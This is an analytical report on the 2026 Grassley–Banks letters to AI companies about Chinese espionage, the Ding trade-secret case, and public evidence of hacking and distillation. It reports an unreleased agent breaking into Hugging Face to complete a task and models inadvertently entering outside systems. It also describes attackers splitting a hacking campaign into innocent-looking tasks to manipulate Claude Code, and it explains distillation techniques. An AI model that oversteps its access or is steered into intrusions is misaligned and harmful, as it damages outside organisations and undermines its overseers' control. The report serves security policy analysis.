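# The Grassley and Banks letters to nine AI companies on Chinese espionage

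## What did the senators ask, and of whom?

On 29 April 2026, Republican US senators Chuck Grassley of Iowa and Jim Banks of Indiana wrote to the chief executives of nine American artificial intelligence companies about espionage by the People's Republic of China (PRC). They asked each company the same nine questions. Most concern how the company vets and monitors its staff, how many of them are Chinese citizens, and how many of those citizens can access its most valuable files. The rest concern theft, especially whether the company could prevent it and whether it would tell the government.

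Grassley chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee. Banks sits on the Senate Armed Services Committee (GigaLaw, *Senator Urges Trump to Encourage 'Open-Weight AI Models'*). Washington was already discussing Chinese copying of American AI when they wrote. A week earlier, on 22 April, Grassley's committee had held a hearing on Chinese theft of American innovation. In written testimony, Toner (2026) listed insiders and computer intrusions among the ways Chinese companies could obtain American secrets. But she also called Chinese AI scientists and engineers genuinely innovative, and thought it a mistake to make policy as if China's progress came only from theft. On 23 April the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, released a memorandum about "industrial-scale" Chinese campaigns to take American AI technology (Washington Examiner, *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal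 US AI technology*, 2026).

The senators sent the letters on 29 April, and Axios broke the story that day in *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards*. Banks's office published the standard text on 30 April in *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026), and the Judiciary Committee followed on 1 May with *Grassley, Banks Press American AI Companies on Chinese Espionage Safeguards*. Because the letters became public in this order, later accounts often date them to May.

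Sources differ on the deadline for answers. Axios reported 20 May, but the standard text on Banks's site, a template with "XXX" in place of the company's name, gives 26 May. Axios quoted from the copy addressed to Amazon, so the individual letters may have carried the earlier date. The senators may also have moved the deadline, or one of the dates may be a mistake. The text on Banks's site is the better authority, so 26 May is the safer date to cite.

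Four of the letters went to large technology companies, addressed to Sundar Pichai at Google, Mark Zuckerberg at Meta, Satya Nadella at Microsoft and Andy Jassy at Amazon. Three went to Sam Altman at OpenAI, Dario Amodei at Anthropic and Elon Musk at xAI, whose companies mainly build frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. The other two went to Ilya Sutskever at Safe Superintelligence and Mira Murati at Thinking Machines Lab, former OpenAI executives who lead younger firms. The senators sent the same questionnaire to very different companies. Amazon has more than a million employees, most of whom have nothing to do with AI. Amazon and Microsoft also rent out data centres where other companies run their models, so some of their staff may work close to those companies' secrets.

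### The argument of the letter

Grassley and Banks begin by claiming that China will do "whatever it takes" to overtake the United States in AI, including corporate espionage. They first cite the case of a Chinese citizen and former Google employee whom a jury convicted earlier in 2026 of stealing confidential information about Google's AI work. A court has since undone part of that result. The senators add that an indictment in the case described PRC-sponsored programmes that offer researchers abroad salaries, research funds or laboratory space in return for bringing their knowledge back to China.

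The senators then cite a report from April 2025, which the text on Banks's site does not identify by title or author. They use it to support the claims that China's Ministry of State Security, an intelligence service, targets ethnic Chinese people as a matter of national policy, and that the Chinese Communist Party intimidates and pressures Chinese citizens and other people of Chinese descent who work on frontier AI abroad. People with relatives or money in mainland China are reportedly the most exposed.

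This evidence does not quite fit the questions that follow it. The April 2025 report, as the senators describe it, is about ancestry and family ties, while the questions are about PRC nationals, meaning Chinese citizens. The headcounts by nationality would therefore miss an American citizen with parents in Shanghai, even though she matches the description of someone the Chinese government could pressure, and would include a Chinese citizen with no remaining ties to the mainland. The senators do not explain why they chose citizenship, though employers can at least count it.

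The last step of the argument concerns model weights. An AI model of this kind consists largely of an enormous set of numbers, which computers adjust repeatedly during training until the model performs its task well. The final values are its weights. The senators describe them, in quotation marks, as "learnable parameters that encode the core intelligence of an AI". The same words appear in the publisher's summary of *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by RAND, an American research organisation. Because weights are digital, a thief can send them to China over a network, and the senators argue that such a theft would be closer to losing a finished product than a blueprint.

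The comparison holds up fairly well. RAND's full report (2024) put the training costs of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, both long since overtaken, at $78 million and nearly $200 million. Someone who copies the weights avoids that expense and doesn't have to gather the data or do the engineering. They still need hardware to run the model, at an estimated cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). They also need the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into, which they might be able to infer from the weights. They could then use the model without the developer's restrictions and without anyone monitoring them.

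However, stolen weights are a copy of one model as it stood on the day of the theft, and the field moves so fast that the copy is soon outdated. The argument also applies only to weights that a company keeps private. Meta has published the weights of many of its models, and RAND observed that once a model is public, there is no value in guarding particular copies.

### Staff and access: questions 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6

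Five of the nine questions are about insiders. *Insider Threat Mitigation*, a guidance page from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, defines an insider as any person who has, or used to have, authorised access to an organisation's resources or knowledge of them. An insider threat is the possibility that such a person will use that access to do harm, and the agency's *Defining Insider Threats* includes unintentional harm. The term therefore covers an engineer who sells files to a foreign government as well as one who accidentally reveals too much over dinner.

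The senators ask in question 1 how each company currently vets its personnel, detects insider threats and monitors people in roles with privileged access. Privileged access is permission, beyond what an ordinary user has, to read, copy or administer sensitive systems. In question 2 they ask which insider weaknesses frontier AI companies have in common and which remedies matter most. Because this question is about the industry, a company can answer it candidly without admitting to weaknesses of its own.

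In Question 4, the senators ask how many people have "direct or indirect" privileged access to model weights or to "weight-adjacent assets", and how that number has changed. A researcher who can open the files that contain the weights has direct access. An administrator who controls the storage system or manages the encryption keys has indirect access, because she could copy the files or let somebody else in even if she never looks at them herself. The senators define neither "indirect" nor "weight-adjacent", but the latter presumably covers assets such as keys, storage systems and training code.

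The answer could depend heavily on how a company defines access. RAND pointed out that most people who use a model's weights in their work do not need full read access, and that a company can give them an interface that lets them run the model but not copy it. A company with such an interface might truthfully report a few people with direct access and far more with indirect access, while another might count only the first group. Nobody could compare their figures without a shared definition.

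In question 5, the senators ask each company how many PRC nationals it employs, how many of those have privileged access to weights or weight-adjacent assets, and how that figure has changed over time. They wrote "employ" here but "people" in question 4, which can include contractors and the staff of a company that rents out data centres. Dividing the number of PRC nationals with access by the question 4 figure might therefore give the wrong share of people with access who are Chinese citizens. The senators also don't say whether to count employees at offices in China.

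In question 6, the senators ask which roles or levels of access, if any, a company considers so sensitive that it bars PRC nationals from holding them. They do not call for such bars. They also ask which posts are the most sensitive and what screening and monitoring apply to everyone who holds them, regardless of nationality.

Axios took the main point of the letters to be that lawmakers were looking at insider access, "not just hacking", and a count of the questions supports this reading. The senators were also concerned about hackers. They end their argument by predicting that Chinese hackers will look hard for ways around access controls, and their questions about securing weights and reporting thefts apply to both insiders and hackers. Axios also said the worry was about employees "with ties to China", which fits the senators' argument better than it fits their questions.

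The nine questions don't mention distillation or sabotage, two subjects a reader might expect. Distillation, the practice of training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, can be done without a spy or access to the weights. It was prominent enough in that month's debate that Toner felt the need to tell the Judiciary Committee it was far from the only threat. In September, Security Today's *CISA expands insider threat guidance* (2026) covered an expanded guide in which the cybersecurity agency warned that an insider with privileged access could sabotage a model by poisoning its training data or altering its parameters. Question 1 is broad enough for a company to discuss sabotage in its answer.

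### Security of the weights: question 3

Question 3 is the most direct of the nine. The senators ask whether the company currently believes it can "robustly" secure its model weights "and other sensitive insights" against PRC threat actors and, if not, what new techniques, policies or other measures it would need. Their underlying fear is exfiltration, the copying of data out of an organisation's systems without permission.

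The question covers both weights and insights, which call for different kinds of protection. A frontier model's weights are terabytes of data that a company can keep on a few guarded servers, and it has some chance of noticing if they are taken. Insights are the techniques and know-how that make models better. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), describes them as spread over code, documents, messages and researchers' heads, so they can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Unlike weights, they let a thief build models of his own. The report cites an estimate that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the computing power language models needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also think that a company might reasonably protect its weights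 to a much higher standard than its insights. Such a company would have to answer yes to one half of question 3 and no to the other.

A company that answered with a plain "no" would also take some risk, because it would be admitting a weakness in writing. The senators did not say in the published text whether they would keep the answers confidential.

### Notice to the government: questions 7 and 8

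In both questions about notification, the senators describe an event and ask what the company's policy is for telling the US government about it. They ask a company without a policy to say so and explain why.

Question 7 covers any theft or intrusion in which a PRC or "foreign-linked" actor accessed, copied or exfiltrated weights or other sensitive information. It includes incidents the company only suspects, and access counts even if nothing was taken. The question would not cover an employee who took the weights to start his own business or sell them to an American rival.

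Question 8 instead concerns the company's own AI models and agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line). The senators ask what a company would do if one of its models tried to exfiltrate weights or pass sensitive information to the PRC, or otherwise acted against its operator's intent in a way that threatened national security. None of this requires a human spy, so vetting staff would not prevent it, and the number of Chinese citizens on the payroll has no bearing on it. The question's inclusion in a letter about Chinese espionage suggests that the senators, or their staff, were already thinking about loss of control over AI systems as a security problem in its own right.

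In August 2026 Banks wrote to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, about AI models that had got into other organisations' computers. His office published the letter with *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models* (2026). An unreleased OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, apparently because it had identified this as the most effective way to finish its task. No human had told it to break in. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion several days before OpenAI realised that its own agent was responsible. Anthropic had separately disclosed that its models had inadvertently accessed systems at three outside organisations.

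As Banks described them, neither case involved stolen weights or a message to China. Question 8 would cover them only under its last and vaguest part, and only if someone judged them a threat to national security. The OpenAI case also shows that any notification policy is limited by how soon a company notices an incident.

### Help wanted: question 9

Finally, the senators ask what support from Congress or the government would help secure AI technology, trade secrets and research against the PRC. Axios read this as a sign that they wanted to work with the companies to find and close gaps, and the rest of the letter mostly supports this reading. Question 3 allows a company to admit that it needs help, and the senators close by praising the recipients' part in keeping America ahead. Axios also wrote that the senators were "demanding" answers, but the senators used the word "request" and mentioned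 no subpoena or penalty for not replying.

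## What did the courts decide in the Google case the letter cites?

The senators' letter cites the case of Linwei Ding, also known as Leon Ding, a former Google software engineer and PRC national. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco found him guilty of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, the graver crime of stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government. In August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, acquitted him of all seven espionage counts because prosecutors had not proved that he intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would. The theft convictions stand, but Ding is appealing.

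### What Ding took, and what he did with it

Google hired Ding in 2019. The Wire China, a magazine about Chinese business, covered the trial and describes him as a mid-level engineer. He worked on the software that lets thousands of AI chips run together as one supercomputer, and his job allowed him to read the kind of documents he later copied.

From 2021 a recruiter introduced him to six companies in China, with little success. In May 2022 he had a video call with the head of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology, a start-up that needed a chief technology officer. On 21 May he uploaded his first batch of Google documents, 129 files, to a personal account. In June Rongshu offered him the job at 100,000 yuan a month, then about $14,800.

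He pasted text and screenshots from Google's internal website into the Notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them. A member of Google's security team testified that the pasting removed details, such as a document's author and folder, that the company's monitoring software relied on to recognise sensitive files.

Published totals for the material Ding took vary widely because they measure different things. By spring 2023 he had uploaded 1,255 documents with about 14,000 pages. Prosecutors alleged that 105 of the documents contained trade secrets, and they counted 2,425 pages of secret material. That count is presumably the source of the "more than two thousand pages" in the Department of Justice's announcement of the verdict, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

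The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) sorts the secrets into seven categories. Three cover tensor processing units (TPUs), the AI chips that Google designs for itself: the parts of the chip, the machines that house it and the software that manages it. Two cover the machines and software for graphics processing units (GPUs), AI chips that Google buys from another company. The last two cover a custom network card that moves data quickly between computers, and the card's software.

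None of the seven categories includes model weights, so a thief with all this material would not have had a model. He would have learned a good deal about how Google builds and runs the computers that train its models. The documents belong with the "other sensitive insights" in the senators' question 3.

Ding spent the winter of 2022–23 in China, where he met investors on Rongshu's behalf. He left Rongshu in late April 2023, around when the copying stopped, and set up his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. He did not tell Google about either company. In May he applied to MiraclePlus, a Beijing investment firm that trains and funds start-ups. According to prosecutors, he listed a Google vice-president he had never met as a reference, gave an email address he had created himself for that person, and submitted a demonstration video of technology that belonged to Google. MiraclePlus admitted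 him and took a 7% stake in Zhisuan.

That autumn Ding looked for customers and partners, including several Chinese state entities. He said that Lingang Group, a state-owned company in Shanghai, had discussed investing 10 million yuan. In a slide he showed investors at a MiraclePlus event in Beijing on 24 November, he promised to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform. In December he applied to a talent programme in Shanghai, one of the state-backed schemes that the senators mention.

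In early December, Google's security staff noticed that Ding had uploaded 66 more files, and an investigator questioned him by video. Ding, who was in China, said he had no other job and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential material. The investigator closed the case. Meanwhile, an intern was scanning Ding's badge at the California office at his request, which made it look as though he was there. At the end of the month, someone outside Google told the company about the Beijing presentation, and its investigators only then found the earlier uploads. The FBI searched Ding's home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

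It isn't clear that any Chinese company gained much from the files. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had sent the alleged secrets to anyone. But activity logs showed that a MiraclePlus executive opened the demonstration video, so if prosecutors were right about its contents, some Google material reached China. Ding could also have passed on what he remembered. When Rongshu's chairman asked him in August 2022 to brief its engineers on Google's internal document library, Ding replied that the documents were confidential but that knowledge was not once a person had left the job.

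### Two crimes and one set of files

Prosecutors first charged Ding in March 2024 with four counts of trade secret theft. In February 2025 they replaced that indictment with a fourteen-count one that charged both theft and espionage for each of the seven categories. The theft and espionage counts covered the same copying, but their wording shows that they differed mainly in the state of mind prosecutors had to prove. The maximum penalties here come from Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

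| | Trade secret theft (18 U.S.C. § 1832) | Economic espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831) |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Knowingly stealing, copying or receiving a trade secret without authorisation | The same |
| Benefit | Intent to benefit anyone other than the owner economically | Intent or knowledge that the crime will benefit a foreign government, or a body or agent of one |
| Injury to the owner | The thief must intend it or know of it | Not an element |
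| Commerce | The secret must relate to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce | Not an element |
| Maximum per count | 10 years and $250,000 | 15 years and $5 million |

Ding asked Judge Chhabria to dismiss the economic espionage charges, arguing that no foreign government had sponsored the theft and that he had disclosed nothing. Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025) reports that Chhabria refused. He held that the statute requires neither sponsorship nor disclosure, and that the benefit to the foreign government can be reputational, strategic or tactical rather than economic.

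He already had doubts about the facts, however. He accepted that a plan to sell services to public universities and city governments was enough for the charge to go ahead. But he called it "dubious" that Ding had wanted to benefit the Chinese state, rather than to benefit himself by using an opportunity the state was offering. At a hearing in April 2025, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*, he had said he couldn't "shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved another country.

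### How each side read the evidence of intent

The trial lasted eleven days in January 2026. Ding's lawyers argued that the documents were personal notes with little value to a competitor, and their expert thought it very implausible that anyone could rebuild Google's system from them. The lawyers didn't deny that Ding had started a company in China while Google was paying him, but they said that many Silicon Valley engineers plan a start-up before they resign and that being a bad employee is not a crime.

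On the espionage counts, prosecutors relied heavily on what Ding had written to investors and officials. A presentation he circulated in November 2023 cited a 2017 notice in which China's State Council, its central government, called for high-performance computing infrastructure. In his talent-programme application, he promised to help China build computing power "on par with the international level". An internal Zhisuan memo from December set out plans to sell to government agencies and universities. The Department of Justice said the evidence also showed that he intended to help two state-controlled entities with an AI supercomputer and research on custom chips. Casey Boome, one of the prosecutors, told the jury that it was legal to want China to succeed, but a crime to steal a company's technology and then offer to build it for a foreign government.

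The presentation and the application are weak evidence that Ding was loyal to the Chinese state. A founder seeking money will tell investors that official policy favours his market, and anyone applying to a government scheme will say his work serves the government's aims. But prosecutors did not need to prove loyalty. Under § 1831, a thief who only wants to get rich is still guilty if he knows his theft will benefit a state-owned customer, and by November 2023 Ding was plainly seeking such customers.

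On 29 January, after about three hours of deliberation, the jury convicted him on all fourteen counts. An FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

### Why the judge acquitted him of espionage

A federal judge can set aside a guilty verdict if no reasonable jury could have reached it on the evidence. Ding's lawyers asked Chhabria to do so in February, and the argument soon focused on dates. Prosecutors had tied every count in the indictment to a period that ended on 17 April 2023, but their evidence that Ding wanted to work with the Chinese state dated from September to December of that year.

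Prosecutors had two answers, both reported in Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*, which covers one of the hearings on the motion. Boome argued that a jury could infer that Ding already had the plan in May 2022 because he later carried it out. Chhabria thought it a "real stretch" to infer from events in the autumn what Ding had intended in the spring.

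The prosecutors also argued that Ding's download of the files from his personal account to his own laptop in December 2023 was part of one continuing crime. By then he was dealing with state-linked organisations. Chhabria replied that the theft was complete in April and that the prosecutors had never told the jury the download was a theft in itself. Ding's lawyer, Grant Fondo, said they could have fixed the problem at trial "with a few sentences".

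Judging by that exchange, the acquittal seems to have resulted partly from how the prosecutors framed their case. If they had charged the December download as a separate theft and argued it to the jury, the evidence of intent would at least have come from around the same time.

Chhabria ruled first on the theft counts, refusing on 29 June to acquit Ding or order a new trial. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) quotes his finding of "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and the company he was forming. Earlier in June, Law360 reported, he had rejected a claim that prosecutors improperly kept people of Chinese descent off the jury.

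On 20 August Judge Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), Chhabria found no sign at trial that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding intended to give trade secrets to anyone in it. At most, the judge found, Ding had formed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government" by late 2023. *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction* (Miller, 2026) quotes Chhabria calling this "the rare criminal trial" in which prosecutors won a conviction without enough evidence on one element of the crime.

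Ding's clumsiness may also have helped him. According to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". In *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*, defence lawyers Adams and Brown (2026) take the ruling to mean that a defendant's ineptitude can undermine the proof that he meant to benefit a foreign state.

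It is hard to say how far the ruling would protect a better-organised thief. If the ruling depended on timing, an engineer who signed up a state-owned customer before he started copying could still be guilty. But Chhabria's remark about making money off the government suggests that he might require more than a sales plan for a conviction, even though he accepted such a plan in 2025 as enough to bring the charge.

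### The sentence, the appeal and the sanctions

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Each theft count carried up to ten years. He also ordered Ding to pay a little over $189,000 in restitution, plus a fine. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, gives the fine as $2,500, while Business Today (2026) gives $25,000. One of these figures probably has a misplaced zero. Miller's is slightly more likely to be right because she was reporting for a specialist legal news service within hours of the hearing, but only the written judgment would settle the question.

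Ding was appealing his conviction in October, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* reported in August that prosecutors could also appeal the acquittal, and that the Justice Department had not said whether it would.

On 19 October, the State Department then announced sanctions on five Chinese entities linked to him: Zhisuan, the MiraclePlus management company, two MiraclePlus venture funds and a related partnership, according to IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026). The government acted under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which it had first used that February against a Russian broker and two companies, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering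 Trade Secrets* (2026).

Once the president has identified an entity under the act, he must impose at least five sanctions from a list, according to the text on govinfo. The Treasury's notice for one of the MiraclePlus funds, reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *October 19, 2026* (2026), freezes the fund's property under US jurisdiction, prohibits all transactions with it except importing goods, and limits loans from American banks. EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026) reports that the government will allow certain transactions until 19 January 2027 to wind down existing business. Beijing strongly objected, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

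These sanctions are consistent with the acquittal, because the act covers foreigners who take part in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets, whether or not a foreign government gains from it. MiraclePlus is a slightly odd target, because prosecutors had told the jury that Ding deceived the firm to get in. But he openly told its investors that he would copy Google's platform, so the firm had reason to wonder where his know-how came from.

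### What is left of the senators' example

Grassley and Banks described the case accurately in April. A jury had convicted a Chinese citizen of stealing confidential information from Google. Their description of talent programmes closely follows a paragraph of the indictment, and they attributed it to an indictment. But the judge had not yet upheld the verdict. Ding's motion for acquittal had been pending since February, and at a hearing on 12 May, less than two weeks after the letters went out, Chhabria seemed inclined to grant part of it.

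The August ruling weakens the senators' use of the case as evidence of Chinese corporate espionage. The case is now evidence that a Chinese citizen stole from his employer to make himself rich. The talent programme doesn't support their argument well either. Ding applied to it more than seven months after the last date in the charges, so it can hardly have prompted the theft.

A weaker version of their point still holds. The Chinese state could have gained from Ding's theft without ordering it or even knowing about it, because its industrial policy helped create a market for what he knew, and a state-owned company was apparently ready to invest in his start-up.

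Many accounts of the case still claim more than the evidence supports. FDD's *Justice Department Marks First Successful Prosecution of Chinese AI-Related Economic Espionage* (2026), a policy brief from a Washington think tank, said days after the verdict that Ding had stolen "on behalf of the Chinese government". An FBI official had used nearly the same words. Some policy papers say he worked with Chinese intelligence officers, but the Justice Department's account of the trial does not mention any. In October, two months after the acquittal, China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) described him as convicted of economic espionage and did not mention that the judge had overturned that part of the verdict.

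The case is still as good an example of an insider threat as it was in April. Ding needed only the access that came with his job and an app included on every Mac, not hacking skills. Google logged its employees' file transfers and restricted these secrets to people who worked with them, yet nineteen months passed between his first upload and the tip that exposed him. Google took the case to the FBI within about a week of understanding what had happened.

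The senators' questions address only part of what went wrong in this case. Question 1, on vetting and monitoring, directly addresses Google's failure. The headcounts in questions 4 and 5 are less useful because they cover people with access to model weights or "weight-adjacent assets", and a company could reasonably decide that an engineer who wrote software for its data centres had access to neither. Google's total of PRC nationals would have included Ding, but it would not have distinguished him from Chinese colleagues who stole nothing. The warning signs in his case were a second job and a large number of uploads, which could have come from an employee of any nationality.

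## What is publicly known of Chinese efforts to obtain American AI?

As of September 2026, nobody had publicly confirmed that China had stolen the weights of a leading American AI model. The best-documented Chinese effort is distillation, which doesn't require access to the weights. There is less public evidence of hacking aimed at AI companies. The senators' claim that Beijing pressures researchers through their relatives and money in China rests almost entirely on anonymous interviews.

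| Method | Best public evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiting staff | Ding's conviction for theft | A court finding, but the judge saw no proof that he meant to help the Chinese state |
| Pressure on staff through family or money | Interviews with former officials | Anonymous and sometimes second-hand |
| Hacking | Phishing emails to OpenAI employees in 2024 | A company's report of a failed attempt |
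| Distillation | Detailed accusations against named Chinese companies | Company reports and government statements |
| Theft of weights | Remarks by people inside AI companies | Anonymous, with no model, date or country given |

### The report behind the letter

The wording of the senators' letter shows that they relied on *America's Superintelligence Project*, an April 2025 report by Harris and Harris. In the text from the Office of Senator Jim Banks, the senators wrote that China's Ministry of State Security "targets ethnic Chinese as a matter of national policy". Harris and Harris (2025) wrote that the ministry does so "as a matter of highest-level national policy". The letter's passage on family and financial ties to the mainland matches the report just as closely.

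Jeremie and Edouard Harris, brothers who run Gladstone AI, spent twelve months on the report and interviewed more than 100 people, including former special forces operators, intelligence professionals, and researchers and executives at AI companies. They name almost none of them, and they replaced redacted passages with rows of asterisks. The report is mainly about how the United States could secure a government-backed project to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, so only a few of its 62 pages cover espionage by staff. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* called the report "hawkish in tone", though the brothers don't argue for or against starting such a project.

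Intelligence professionals told Harris and Harris that Chinese officials escalate the pressure in steps. The officials begin with small punishments, such as limiting a relative's healthcare or career, and can go on to seize property, imprison relatives or intimidate people in the United States. The brothers write that officials pressure US citizens of Chinese origin as well as Chinese citizens, particularly those with family or money on the mainland.

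Their most vivid evidence is a story about a power cut that left a student dormitory in Berkeley offline. The Chinese students reportedly panicked because they had to check in at set times, and a missed check-in might mean that a mother's insulin didn't arrive. A dormitory assistant told counterintelligence staff, and a former national security executive later told the brothers. The story doesn't involve AI researchers, and in their pages on personnel the brothers describe no case in which an AI company employee handed over secrets under this kind of pressure. The closest they come is a former intelligence official's remark that China had acquired unpublished Google research and made it widely available to its university students, but they don't explain how China got it.

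The evidence on ethnicity is even thinner. In a footnote, Harris and Harris concede that public sources have tended to stress Chinese nationality, and they base the claim about ethnicity on what "several former defense and intelligence officers" told them. They add that some of Xi Jinping's statements are consistent with it, and link to an Al Jazeera article about his call for ethnic Chinese people to tell Beijing's story. That is a request for good publicity, not an effort to recruit spies. The former officers may well be right, since they could know of secret cases, but outsiders can't check. The senators repeated the claim without the footnote.

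The brothers also write that all the leading American labs are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", a judgement they later attribute to a former defence official with long experience of counterintelligence. They recommend assuming that the Chinese government knows all the labs' algorithmic secrets and has passed them on to Chinese companies, though they admit they have no specific information about which ones. That may be a sensible assumption for someone planning a secret government project, but it doesn't establish that the thefts took place.

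The brothers cite real, publicly documented cases, including the phishing of OpenAI employees, the Ding case, and Chinese hackers' theft of a Microsoft cryptographic key that gave access to sensitive data on the company's cloud servers. They overstate the Ding case by writing that Ding "siphoned" secrets to Chinese firms, which goes beyond what prosecutors showed at his trial.

### Hacking aimed at AI companies

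In May 2024, suspected Chinese hackers emailed OpenAI employees while posing as ChatGPT users who needed help. According to OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024), the attached file would have displayed a list of error messages while installing software in the background. The hackers could have used that software to run commands, take screenshots and copy files. After hearing about the campaign from an outside source, OpenAI found that its security systems had kept the emails out of employees' corporate inboxes, but the hackers had also written to personal accounts.

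Toner, who runs a research centre at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, told Grassley's committee that an attacker got into OpenAI's internal communication channels in 2023 and took information about how the company develops its technology. She did not blame China. According to the headline of the New York Times article she cites, the theft only raised fears that China could do the same. She also described a breach in April 2026 at Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American AI companies. She did not identify the hackers, who took four terabytes of data, much of it probably useful for training advanced models.

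Public reporting on Chinese hacking since then mostly concerns the technology industry as a whole. China-linked groups carried out more than 58% of the state-sponsored "targeted intrusions" against technology companies between April 2025 and March 2026, according to the security company CrowdStrike (2026). One group tried to get into accounts at more than 340 organisations, most of them American, by guessing login details. But CrowdStrike wrote only that AI capabilities were "likely" a high-value target, and it named no AI developer among the victims in its summary. CrowdStrike (2026) went further in the headline of another announcement of the same findings, writing that China "Steals AI Capabilities It Can't Build". The company sells protection against such attacks, so its more cautious wording is safer to rely on.

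The hackers' ability is in little doubt. Semafor's *US blames Chinese company for NASA, DOJ hacks* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the FBI traced break-ins across every branch of the federal government to a private Chinese company, which sold stolen information to China's intelligence services. The victims included the Federal Reserve and the Senate. Beijing has denied engaging in hacking.

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into trying to break into about 30 organisations around the world. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, Fortune (2025) reported. The attackers had split the work into small tasks that looked innocent. They could use the model against others as ordinary users without stealing anything from Anthropic,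 so the case is not an example of Chinese efforts to obtain American AI, though people often cite it in that context.

### How distillation works

To distil a model, a developer sends it many prompts, collects the replies and trains another model on them. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes several ways to use a stronger model to improve another. A company that wants to improve its model's programming could ask the stronger model for thousands of solved exercises and train on the solutions. It could try to get the stronger model to write out its reasoning step by step, which American developers often hide because rivals can learn so much from it. It could also have the stronger model remove faulty examples from its training data, or grade its own model's attempts so that its model learns which approaches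 succeed.

Distillation gives the company text from the stronger model, but the company still has to build and train a model of its own. Stolen weights would give it the stronger model itself. Toner told the senators that distillation can speed up or replace some phases of development but can't be used to steal a model wholesale.

Distillation is also a normal practice. Google makes its small, fast Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models. American companies object when a competitor distills their models, and their terms of service forbid it. Doing so is therefore primarily a breach of contract, though Toner thought it might also count as improperly acquiring a trade secret if a rival used it to recreate training data. American export controls did not cover distillation in June 2026, as Osmonbekov (2026) reported in Fortune.

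### What the companies found

The most detailed public accusation came in February 2026, when Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* alleged that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the developers went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

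Anthropic identified the companies from internet addresses, payment methods and other data attached to the requests, and said it had traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers. Outsiders can't examine that data, and Anthropic has an interest in the matter, since it competes with these companies and argues that their campaigns strengthen the case for the chip export controls it supports. The basic accusation is still quite credible, because other companies had seen some of the same activity on their own platforms, and OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, as Just Security reported.

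The scale is harder to judge, especially for DeepSeek. CNAS cites an estimate by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert that the 16 million exchanges contained between 150 and 400 billion tokens. DeepSeek is thought to have used 6.4 billion tokens of examples to fine-tune R1, the model that made it famous. CNAS argues that even split between three companies, the amount from the exchanges would be larger "by orders of magnitude".

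That overstates it, because an equal split would give each company roughly 8 to 21 times the R1 figure, about one order of magnitude, and the split was far from equal. Anthropic counted more than 13 million exchanges by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and only about 150,000 by DeepSeek, less than 1% of the total. If DeepSeek's exchanges were of average length, it collected between 1.4 and 3.6 billion tokens, less than the R1 dataset. Anthropic may have missed some of DeepSeek's traffic, but the activity it detected is much stronger evidence against MiniMax than against DeepSeek.

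A later campaign was bigger than all three combined. According to a news report carried by Euronext, Anthropic told two senators in June that operators affiliated with Alibaba had carried out more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. The campaign began on 22 April, the day of Grassley's hearing on Chinese theft, and lasted just over six weeks.

### What the US government alleges

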